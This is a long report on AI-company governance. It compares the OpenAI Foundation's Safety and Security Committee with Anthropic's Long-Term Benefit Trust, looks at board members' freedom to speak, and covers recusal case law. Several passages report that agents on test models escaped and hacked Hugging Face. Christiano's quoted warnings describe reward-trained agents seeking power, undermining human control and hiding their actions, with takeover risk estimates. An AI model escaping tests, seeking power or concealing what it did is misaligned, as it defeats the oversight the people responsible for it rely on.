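Mapping more of these ties would help, and software now makes that easier. In *Who Sits Where?*, Sancheti, Karlapalem and Vemuri (2026) traced more than 50,000 directors across 85,000 Indian companies and used language models to look for family and professional relationships among them. They did not measure whether those relationships changed any company's behaviour. The same method could find connections among AI organizations that a list of directors leaves out, but only those mentioned online.

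## How do OpenAI's shared boards and Anthropic's outside trust compare?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a body meant to stop profit from overriding the company's mission. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, the company the Foundation oversees. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which consists of outsiders who own no stake in Anthropic and elect most of its board. The Foundation has much stronger powers, including the power to halt a release, but its directors are closer to the business than Anthropic's trustees are.

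### How the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group

When OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation owned about 26 percent of the Group, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI. A 26 percent stake would not normally control a company. The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, and works like this:

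1. The Foundation's board uses the Class N shares to appoint every director of the Group. It can also remove them.
2. The Group's directors choose the chief executive and make the largest decisions about the business.
3. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or its material assets, or to create other shares that vote on directors.
4. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, or SSC, can stop the Group from releasing a model.

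These rights appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between OpenAI and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Under its terms, the Foundation could still lose control. The Foundation has the "sole" power to appoint directors, but the clause on removing them lacks that word, so other shareholders may be able to remove directors too. The Foundation's board can also give up its Class N shares.

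The size of the Foundation's ordinary stake has little effect on its control but a large effect on its motives. The more the Group is worth, the more the Foundation can give away, and it will receive additional shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI says this aligns the two organizations' incentives, but it also gives the Foundation, as overseer, a reason to dislike delays. The Foundation's directors don't receive the money themselves, but as Strine argued in the Oracle case, people can care a great deal about the fortunes of an institution they serve.

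### Nine people with two jobs

OpenAI added three directors in 2026, which brought the Foundation's board to eleven:

- On both boards: Bret Taylor, who chairs both and runs the AI company Sierra; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer; David Vélez, who runs the bank Nubank; and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY.
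- On the Foundation's board only: Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September. Both may attend the Group's board meetings as non-voting observers.

OpenAI says it shares directors "to avoid fragmented governance". The overlap extends to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt releases. Just after the restructuring, Fortune (2025) described the SSC as a panel of four. Kolter was then the only Foundation director outside the Group's board, so the other three members must have sat on both boards. Christiano has since joined the committee. If nobody has left, three of its five members still owe the Group a duty of loyalty as its directors.

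Six directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics that includes the advocacy group Encode AI. Taylor's company builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company, Quora, and the banks that Vélez and Vince run are major customers. Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres, and Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, Altman and D'Angelo also own shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California.

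Most of these ties give a director a private interest in OpenAI releasing better models sooner, because its customers and suppliers tend to gain when it does. None of the ties shows that a director put such an interest ahead of OpenAI's mission. The agreement requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, but it lets the Group's board decide who qualifies.

### What the attorneys general obtained

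OpenAI originally proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business altogether. It dropped that plan after pressure from Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In exchange for not objecting to the revised plan, the two attorneys general obtained about twenty commitments. These matter most for safety:

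- On safety and security, the Group's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" besides the mission.
- The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation. A contract with the Group gives it "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
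- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the Group, but may attend all its board and committee meetings. The chair receives the papers its directors regularly get and any further safety information they see.
- The Group must lend the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
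- A second director must serve only on the Foundation's board within a year.

Directors of a public benefit corporation must normally balance the mission against shareholders' profits, as Anthropic's still do, but the mission-only rule bars OpenAI Group's directors from weighing profits on questions of safety or security. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the rule the most important concession, although the coalition opposed the restructuring as a whole.

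The SSC's power depends heavily on which decisions count as safety matters, and OpenAI has not publicly explained where it draws the line. For example, a decision to resume training after a security lapse could be a matter of safety or of schedule. The contract that contains the SSC's approval right isn't public either. If the Group ignored the committee, the Foundation's board would have to decide whether to enforce that contract, and nine of the board's eleven members also govern the Group.

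OpenAI appointed Christiano as the second Foundation-only director about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this satisfied the agreement, but the Delaware and California texts differ. Delaware's requires two directors who do not serve on the Group's board, while California's requires that "at least one current NFP director", besides the SSC's chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI itself said in 2025 that a second director would "transition" to that role. Read literally, California's text means that a current director would leave the Group's board. Appointing a newcomer left all the existing overlaps in place, though someone with Christiano's background may well be more useful to the committee than a banker who had left the Group's board.

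### Has the committee ever delayed a release?

Kolter testified in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, that the SSC had "formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions. He said its questions had also delayed other releases and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which published the testimony, found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when the delays happened or why.

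Kolter was describing his own committee's performance, but he was under oath. His testimony does not establish how much the delays hurt OpenAI. A week's wait for more test results would show that the committee functions, but a three-month wait while a competitor took the lead would show that it can resist commercial pressure.

The SSC may not have been responsible for the best-known slowdown. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes that decision to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities, and does not mention the SSC.

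The Hugging Face breach in July showed a limit of any veto over releases, because the agents that escaped were running on models still in testing. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that the tests did not need to stop. They patched a server that the agents had crashed on July 4, then resumed testing on July 7. The SSC oversees development as well as release, so the decision to resume arguably fell within its remit. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs.

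A part-time committee could easily have missed them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff to help the SSC oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking, and as of September it had no chief executive. Taylor, the chair of both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation could address this without anyone's permission by borrowing staff from the Group, since its board makes the final decision on which staff it may borrow.

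### How Anthropic's trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats and owns a special class of Anthropic's shares, Class T, which pay nothing but allow the trustees to elect and remove certain directors. Legally, it is a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of particular people. It shares Anthropic's purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

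The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised set amounts of money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic said in 2023 that phasing in this power would let it correct mistakes in an experimental structure. It also thought that a young company works better with fewer people to satisfy. The board later grew to seven, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees became a majority in 2026 when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined.

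That majority soon lapsed, at least for a time. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reported in early October that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. Of the six remaining directors, the trust had elected Narasimhan, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, and shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has the deciding vote in a tie. The trustees can restore their majority by filling the vacant seat.

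A large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under what the company calls "failsafe" provisions. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic said it included these provisions because people rarely get something so new right on the first try. According to loops, the company's certificate of incorporation contains no such override, so it is presumably in the trust agreement, which is not public. Outsiders therefore can't work out how many votes it would take.

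### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Anthropic says trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic". Nine people have served so far.

| Trustee | Main job when serving | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah, chair | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Current |
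| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Current |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist; former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Current: joined June 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist, Harvard University | Current: joined October 2026 |
| Mariano-Florentino "Tino" Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Former |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action, a global health charity | Former |
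| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US, a group of effective altruism charities | Former |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | Former: left April 2024 |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND, a policy research institute | Former: left December 2023 |

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the current members and reports that the fifth seat is empty.

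Matheny left within months of the trust's launch. Anthropic said he wanted to avoid possible conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. RAND advises governments, and its advice on AI could help or hurt Anthropic. Matheny had no stake in the company to sell, so the conflict was between two duties, and resigning from one post was the surest way to end it. Similar reasoning seems to apply to Fontaine and Cuéllar, whose think tanks also work on AI policy. Perhaps RAND was closer to the drafting of rules, or perhaps Matheny was more cautious.

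Trustees without a financial stake are disinterested, but personal or professional ties can still compromise their independence. Christiano became a trustee about six years after he had shared a house with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Cuéllar ran the think tank where Holden Karnofsky worked before joining Anthropic. Shah used to be a managing director of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. Nothing suggests that any of them was lenient with Anthropic, and the newest members, Bernanke and Stubbs, have no publicly known links of this kind. But a judge who reasoned as Strine did in the Oracle case would consider the shared house relevant to Christiano's independence.

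### What a stock market listing would change

Anthropic filed publicly for a listing on October 26, 2026. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust remains and keeps its right to elect "a majority of the authorized members" of the board. That majority is counted by seats, whether or not they are filled, so a vacancy like the one in October could again leave the trust's directors without a working majority.

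The listing would also give Anthropic's seven co-founders control that rivals the trust's. A company they own would hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. Public investors would get one vote per share and could not outvote the founders on those matters while the Class F share exists. Lichtenberg explains that this share keeps its power even if the founders give away nearly all their other stock, and disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the arrangement for 90 days.

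Employees other than the founders will receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the main threat to the trustees would now come from people who work at Anthropic rather than from outside investors. Many of these people took the job because of the company's mission and also hold a great deal of its stock. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but that it concentrates authority in a small group.

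OpenAI has ruled out a listing in 2026 and may attempt one in 2027. The Foundation's veto over new voting shares would give it a strong position in planning the listing, if its directors chose to use the veto. Fried, a commentator, told Fortune (2026) that if the 2025 terms lowered OpenAI's valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to loosen them. California must agree to any termination of its agreement. For a change of control or a weakening of the Class N shares, however, the agreement entitles Bonta to 21 days' notice but does not explicitly let him refuse.

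### The same tests for both

| Test | OpenAI Foundation and its SSC | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in the company | About 26 percent in October 2025 | None |
| People in common with the company's board | Nine of eleven directors | None among current trustees |
| Who chooses new overseers | The Foundation's directors | The trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| Power over the company's board | Appoints all directors | Elects a majority of seats |
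| Information | Shared directors see everything the Group's board sees; two observers attend its meetings | Notice of certain major actions, plus whatever Anthropic shares |
| What it can block | Releases, a change of mission, a sale | Nothing directly, except some changes to its own shares |
| Who can enforce its duties | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Anthropic and some large, long-term stockholders |

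Suppose a developer's safety team reports on a Friday that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but the chief executive wants to release it on Monday. At OpenAI, the SSC could meet over the weekend and halt the release. At Anthropic, the trustees could only urge the board to act, then replace the directors they had elected if those directors refused. Anthropic's directors could stop the release themselves, but with a board seat empty and the vote tied three to three, the chief executive would decide.

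Overseers in both arrangements can act on a safety report only if they hear about it. At OpenAI, Kolter has a right to the safety information that the Group's directors receive, but he can miss anything that managers don't pass on to them. Anthropic's trustees have weaker access to information. They are entitled to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, and they advise its leadership on critical decisions, as Anthropic noted when Bernanke joined. The directors they choose will know much more, but under Delaware law these directors owe no special duty to the trust and may have to keep the company's confidential information from it.

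The two arrangements differ most in enforcement. Jennings legally represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are "all of humanity", and Bonta can take disputes over his agreement to a San Francisco court. He has already sued over the Hugging Face breach. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* targets both the Foundation and the Group, and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The claims rest on California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than the 2025 agreement, so the case may never settle what the SSC was required to do.

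Anthropic's trust has no comparable public enforcer in its published terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers, who wrote that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. If the trustees grew too friendly with Anthropic, the right to go to court would belong to Anthropic and its investors, who would have the least reason to complain.

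### The best arguments for and against each

OpenAI's defenders can point out that its overseer has binding legal powers and has used them. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta argued that the concessions he secured would ensure that OpenAI puts safety first. Sharing directors also has advantages, since the directors can't claim ignorance of what the company is doing and managers can't easily play one board off against the other.

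Critics answer that people can't supervise themselves. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the Foundation's board "overwhelmingly conflicted", and the *Weinberger* case shows why a court might agree. Two directors who served both Signal and UOP used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal, and UOP's other directors never saw it. At the Foundation, only Kolter and Christiano can take the nonprofit's side without also answering for the company. That is an improvement on when Kolter was the only one, but two votes out of eleven would not win a dispute over approving a sale.

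The case for Anthropic's trust is that it separates the people who judge the company from the people who profit from it. Trustees gain nothing when Anthropic's valuation rises, and their fellow trustees decide whether to reappoint them. The directors they elect can do things the SSC cannot, such as fire the chief executive. Rather than rule on individual releases, the trustees were meant to focus on extreme events and long-range questions. For those, choosing good directors in advance may matter more than a veto.

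Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its recent choices of directors support him. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell was a senior finance executive, and Narasimhan runs a drug company. They know how to govern a large firm, and Narasimhan has worked under strict safety regulation for years, but none of them specializes in how AI models fail. No trustee has been a specialist in this since Christiano left. These directors may depend on Anthropic's managers to tell them when a model is dangerous, and having no shares doesn't remove that dependence.

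In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) doubts that the differences matter much. He argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all need enormous amounts of capital and resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest", whatever their legal form. The need for capital is real, since Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count. But "any" is too strong for OpenAI, where a committee delayed two models and the company slowed a third. If OpenAI disclosed how long the committee's two delays lasted and what they cost, outsiders could judge how far off Lévesque's claim is. The yearly progress report that California requires would be an obvious place to disclose this.

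## What happens to a safety researcher's voice on a developer's board?

A safety researcher who joins a developer's board can usually still speak about AI in general but finds it harder to criticize the developer. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. She says Sam Altman then tried to get her off the board. When Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he declined to endorse or criticize OpenAI's safety practices. He has since warned the public that AI may soon escape human control.

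### Toner's comparison with Anthropic

Toner was a researcher at Georgetown University while she served on OpenAI's board. Her paper, *Decoding Intentions*, is about costly signals, meaning promises or actions that would hurt a company that didn't mean them. Holding back a finished product is more convincing than a statement about safety that any company could make, because the company gives up sales and attention.

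The paper used OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper criticized the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety that the hype may have started. It praised Anthropic for initially holding back its own chatbot, Claude.

In an email seen by The New York Times and quoted by Futurism, Altman complained that the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data breach. He wrote, "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

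He had a point. A regulator might treat a director's criticism as an admission from someone who knows the facts, and most companies would want a director to raise a complaint with colleagues before publishing it. But his reasoning applies to any criticism, however accurate. A researcher who accepted it could publish only praise about OpenAI, and readers would have to discount that praise.

Toner doesn't seem to have revealed any secrets, since both product launches were public. She said in 2024 that OpenAI's board had no advance notice of ChatGPT and learned of it on Twitter. If so, she had no inside knowledge of the launch to leak. She also owed her loyalty to a nonprofit whose mission was to benefit humanity, so she could have argued that an honest comparison served the mission even if it embarrassed the company.

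Her main complaint, in an interview reported by Fortune (2024), was that Altman then "started lying to other board members" to push her out. The Decoder cites a similar account from The New Yorker, which relied on a source familiar with the events. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, so this version comes mostly from Altman's opponents or unnamed sources.

### How much the paper mattered in November 2023

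The board dismissed Altman about a month after the paper came out. In an early report, The Decoder called the dispute one of the main reasons for the dismissal, at least from Toner's perspective.

Later evidence makes the paper look less important. *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2025) summarises testimony by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the four directors who dismissed Altman. According to this summary, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo arguing for the removal and had planned it for over a year with Mira Murati, another senior executive. The planning would have started well before the paper appeared. Mowshowitz concludes that the crisis was primarily about lying and management.

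Toner's account fits this. She told the interviewer that after years of such incidents the four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". In a call after his dismissal, the board pressed Altman to acknowledge a pattern of deception, according to reporting by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #16*. The argument over the paper probably gave the directors a new example of what already worried them. It may also have hurried them, because they would have lost a vote if Altman had removed Toner.

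Toner left OpenAI's board because Altman returned as chief executive after the board dismissed him, so her departure is not a clear case of a director losing a seat for publishing criticism. Still, a researcher considering a seat there today would notice that Altman objected to Toner's paper and that she left the board within two months.

### Christiano's appointment

By contrast, when the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. Altman, who had treated a director's criticism as damaging in 2023, is one of the ten directors who serve with Christiano.

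Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that he still heads, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). So the head of a safety organization now helps govern OpenAI. He also advises a US government agency, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI.

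On September 9, 2026, Christiano explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* why he thought the danger was close. AI might take over AI research within months or years, and better models would then do better research and produce still better models. Within six months of full automation, he wrote, algorithms might improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He added that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done.

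He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three years. He added that these numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

Christiano did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it rose to the occasion. He was also encouraged that the other members of the SSC, the committee that can halt a release, took the problem seriously. But he wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular", and he asked the world to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

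That advice is sensible, because outsiders cannot tell from his presence on the board whether OpenAI is careful. But it leaves them without a judgment that he is becoming well placed to make. Toner's paper told readers which of two companies had behaved better at a particular moment. Christiano does not say in his statement whether OpenAI is safer than Anthropic, and much of the information readers would need to judge for themselves, such as the reasons for the SSC's past delays, is not public.

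### What he has said since joining

Christiano has spoken publicly about AI risk, including at three lectures he gave in Toronto in November. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that the first opened with a warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He also discussed how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026).

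A few days later he told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also wanted developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security, which he thought would take at least months. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

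Here a serving director criticized OpenAI by name. However, he criticized Anthropic alongside it, and at least some of the break-ins were already public. He also stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, and he did not say where anyone at either company stood on a pause.

The press mostly ignored the "private citizen" label. Newsweek, The Next Web and Futurism all called Christiano an OpenAI board member in their headlines. Altman was right that a director's words carry weight, and the seat probably gave Christiano a larger audience for his general warnings.

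It also brought accusations of hypocrisy. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, argues that Christiano's actions undermine his position, and asks why anyone who believed such things wouldn't be "ripping the wires out of the walls". But someone who thinks the risk is high has more reason to want a vote on a committee that can stop a release. It would be more damaging if Christiano had that vote and did not use it, but the public currently cannot check whether that is the case.

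Wilkins also suggests that 50-50 may be the best odds humanity can get. In the passage he quotes, Christiano gave those odds for building AI as quickly and easily as possible. Christiano's overall estimate was "maybe 20 percent" that misalignment would disrupt normal life within a year, which included collateral damage as well as death or enslavement.

### The agreement he signed in 2021

A contract may explain Christiano's earlier silence about OpenAI. OpenAI used to have departing employees sign an agreement never to criticize the company. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison (2024), even acknowledging the agreement broke it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose shares probably worth millions of dollars.

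After this became public, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted more than 500 former employees who might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported being free of the agreement. The list included Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests developers' models. Piper later wrote that she was quite confident OpenAI had released most of the signatories and that most of them hadn't announced it.

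When readers asked Christiano about the agreement in September 2026, he confirmed he had signed the standard version and had never discussed it publicly. He disagreed with one reader's source about the agreement's legal and practical effects. He also said he held no OpenAI equity when he joined the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the institute's parent agency, and holds none now.

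If he had no shares to lose, the threat of losing them cannot explain anything he left unsaid while in government. It is unclear from his answer whether he held any between leaving OpenAI and taking that job. One reader had worried that his silence about the agreement suggested he might be less willing to blow the whistle, but found his explanation reasonable.

Because the agreement was secret, an outsider who noticed before 2024 that former employees rarely criticized OpenAI might have concluded that they had few complaints.

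### Is influence inside worth a quieter voice outside?

Christiano also posted his statement on an online forum, where it started an argument. One critic resigned from Constellation, the Berkeley research centre, because Christiano's worldview had been the biggest influence on its strategy. The critic believed that AI companies had captured much of the AI safety field and that researchers could resist only by discussing those companies honestly. The critic wrote that Christiano, by associating himself with OpenAI, was committing not to discuss them honestly. The critic had also been affiliated with OpenAI and thought such ties had damaged researchers' integrity before.

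The prediction seems too strong so far, given what Christiano said about OpenAI's security in November. But he was discussing a weakness OpenAI shared with its main competitor. A harder test would be a failure unique to OpenAI, or one that Altman would rather not discuss.

Another reader doubted that the public was losing much, since Christiano had largely stopped commenting on the forum when he entered government. This reader saw nothing wrong with some researchers speaking less in public so that they can reason with a company or government from inside, while others stay outside and speak freely. Someone replied that it was crazy for the world to make people choose, and could not think of an independent writer with similar views who published as much as Christiano once had.

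The argument for dividing the work this way depends on having enough people for both jobs and the inside job being worth doing. Christiano's vote may be worth more than anything he could publish if the SSC can hold back a dangerous model over managers' objections. But if the committee mostly approves what managers propose, the field has given up some of his candour for very little. The two delays that Zico Kolter described in court are some evidence that the committee can hold models back, though he also said it had met no pushback.

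### Why a director stays silent

A director may say little about their company to protect its secrets, out of tact toward colleagues, or because they now think better of it. Outsiders see the same silence in each case, but each reason should leave different evidence.

| Reason | What the director avoids saying | What would end the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal confidentiality | Facts the company has not published | The company publishes them or gives permission |
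| Tact toward colleagues | Criticism, even of public events | Leaving the board, or speaking privately |
| Changed beliefs | Nothing: they would defend the company if asked | New evidence that the company is careless |

Public incidents are a good test of whether confidentiality explains a director's silence, because a duty to keep secrets does not usually stop a director from discussing what is already public. Christiano discussed the Hugging Face breach in Toronto. Kolter, who chairs the same committee, had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent safety incidents by early September, according to a TechCrunch report that Syzov (2026) published in Ukrainian. Confidentiality alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Kolter may have worried that people would take a chair's remarks as the committee's official view.

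Tact is easiest to detect by comparing how a director talks about similar failures at their own company and at a competitor. For Christiano there is also more direct evidence, since replies to his forum comments indicate that he had told readers he was softening his tone because he was a director. One reader found this funny in weeks when newspapers were reporting on rogue AIs. Another thought it useful to know, since people could then imagine the harsher version. A third still found the statement starker than his earlier writing, and suggested that the growing danger had sharpened his tone despite the softening effect of the board seat.

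If a director's beliefs have changed, the change should show in private as well as in public, and should last after the director leaves the board. Christiano's estimate of the risk for the following year rose from 4 percent in September to roughly 10 percent in November, although the first figure was for losing control of AI and the second for a takeover. He pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, so he may have changed his mind. He may also have chosen a cautious number for his first statement as a director. If independent researchers who followed the same results raised their estimates by a similar amount, it would be more likely that he had changed his mind.

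Even a sincere change of mind can come from spending time with colleagues rather than from evidence. A director who becomes less worried should therefore be able to give reasons that an outsider can check.

Toner's case is easier to interpret because she spoke soon after leaving the board and again months later. In December 2023 she declined to explain in detail why the board had dismissed Altman. By May 2024 she was accusing him of lying, though she said she still couldn't share every example. Her opinion of these past events probably hadn't changed much in between, so tact or legal caution better explains her earlier reticence.

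The best evidence would be directors' votes and what they wrote at the time, but companies rarely publish these records. Sutskever's 52-page memo, for example, came up in sworn testimony about two years after the crisis, in a lawsuit unrelated to whether safety researchers can speak freely.

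## When does recusal protect independence?

Recusal means staying out of discussions and votes on a matter, and not receiving information about it, because of a conflict of interest. It protects an organization's independence if the remaining people can do the work properly and the recused person has no other way to influence the result. Paul Christiano and Matt Clifford both relied on recusal in September 2026, when each combined a role at a government body with a new post at a developer or the nonprofit that controls one. Clifford announced within five days that he would give up the government role.

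### The steps of a complete recusal

For a director, a complete recusal goes like this:

1. The director discloses the tie as soon as the matter is in sight.
2. The directors without a conflict decide whether the tie creates one. The director may answer their questions but does not judge their own case.
3. The director leaves the room, or the call, before the discussion starts.
4. They receive no papers on the matter, either before or after the meeting.
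5. They do not lobby colleagues or staff about it.
6. They do not vote.
7. The minutes record what the director disclosed, what the others decided, and when the director left and came back.

Withholding papers from a director can be legally difficult, because directors are normally entitled to see their organization's information, including the legal advice it receives. Bloomberg Law's *So You've Got a Shareholder Nominated Director, Now What* advises a board that considers a director an adversary on a particular matter to tell them so promptly and clearly. Otherwise a court might find that the director could still reasonably regard the board's lawyers as their own.

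Minutes let someone check a recusal years later. In a dispute over the sale of the biotech company Bioverative, a Delaware court refused to accept the company's account of some events because the board's minutes did not mention them, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Decision Expands the Court’s Approaches on Director Independence*.

### Why abstaining from the vote is not enough

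Delaware's judges have worked out much of the doctrine in lawsuits over company deals. *In re Tri-Star Pictures* (1995) concerned the film company's purchase of Coca-Cola's entertainment business. The Court of Chancery accepted that a director who plays no role in deciding on a deal is generally not liable for the board's decision. But it declined to treat abstaining from the vote as automatic protection, since a director could help design a deal and then skip the meeting that approves it.

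Shareholders of the restaurant company Fat Brands accused a director of something similar in *Harris v. Junger* (2022). The director had owned shares in the company that was merging with Fat Brands, and he abstained from the final vote. But he had sat on the first committee that considered the merger, and he was still on the board while it discussed the deal at regular meetings, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Denies Motion To Dismiss Breach Of Fiduciary Duty* (2022). Judge Sam Glasscock let the claim against him proceed, writing that directors who helped negotiate a deal cannot "shield themselves from any exposure to liability" by missing the vote, as Hunton's *For Directors in Delaware, Voting Abstention is Not Guaranteed Protection* reports. Glasscock had refused to dismiss the case against another abstaining director a few months earlier, in *Lockton v. Rogers*,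 according to the DealLawyers.com post *Fiduciary Duty* (2022). Neither ruling found that the director had done anything wrong.

A director with a conflict risks personal liability by voting. Adam Jerney did not instigate the unfair bonuses at Valeant Pharmaceuticals, but he voted for them and received $3 million. The court made him repay the whole bonus with interest and held him liable for further damages, according to Justia's *Valeant Pharmaceuticals International v. Adam Jerney*.

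A recusal can also begin properly and then fail, as Will (2026) described in *Dodiya v. Franklin*. Her account comes from a shareholder's complaint, which she had to accept as true at that stage of the case. In June 2023 an investment company controlled by Martin Franklin offered to buy the sweetener maker Whole Earth Brands. His son Michael was Whole Earth's chief executive and one of its seven directors. Michael recused himself and left the meeting, but he refused to sign a promise not to seek or share confidential information about the sale. The board put him on leave.

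By early October, the directors knew that he had sent confidential financial information to his father's firm. Later that month they sent him board papers that included material from the committee handling the sale, then let him attend a meeting where the committee reported on his father's offer. He withdrew again before the final vote, so someone who looked only at the vote would have seen nothing wrong. The committee kept minutes for just two of its twenty meetings, and the company told shareholders that he had received no information about the sale process.

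Will held that the board may have been grossly negligent, so the directors could not yet use the safe harbors in Delaware's corporation law. She also let a loyalty claim against Michael Franklin go ahead, partly because the alleged leaks came before he recused himself. She dismissed the claims against five other directors because the complaint alleged carelessness rather than bad faith.

A safety organization could make the same mistakes without a merger. If a director who advises a developer helps plan an evaluation in January but doesn't disclose the tie until June, recusal in June does not undo the director's part in the planning. The other directors have to maintain the information barrier themselves, since the recused director may have good reason to want the papers.

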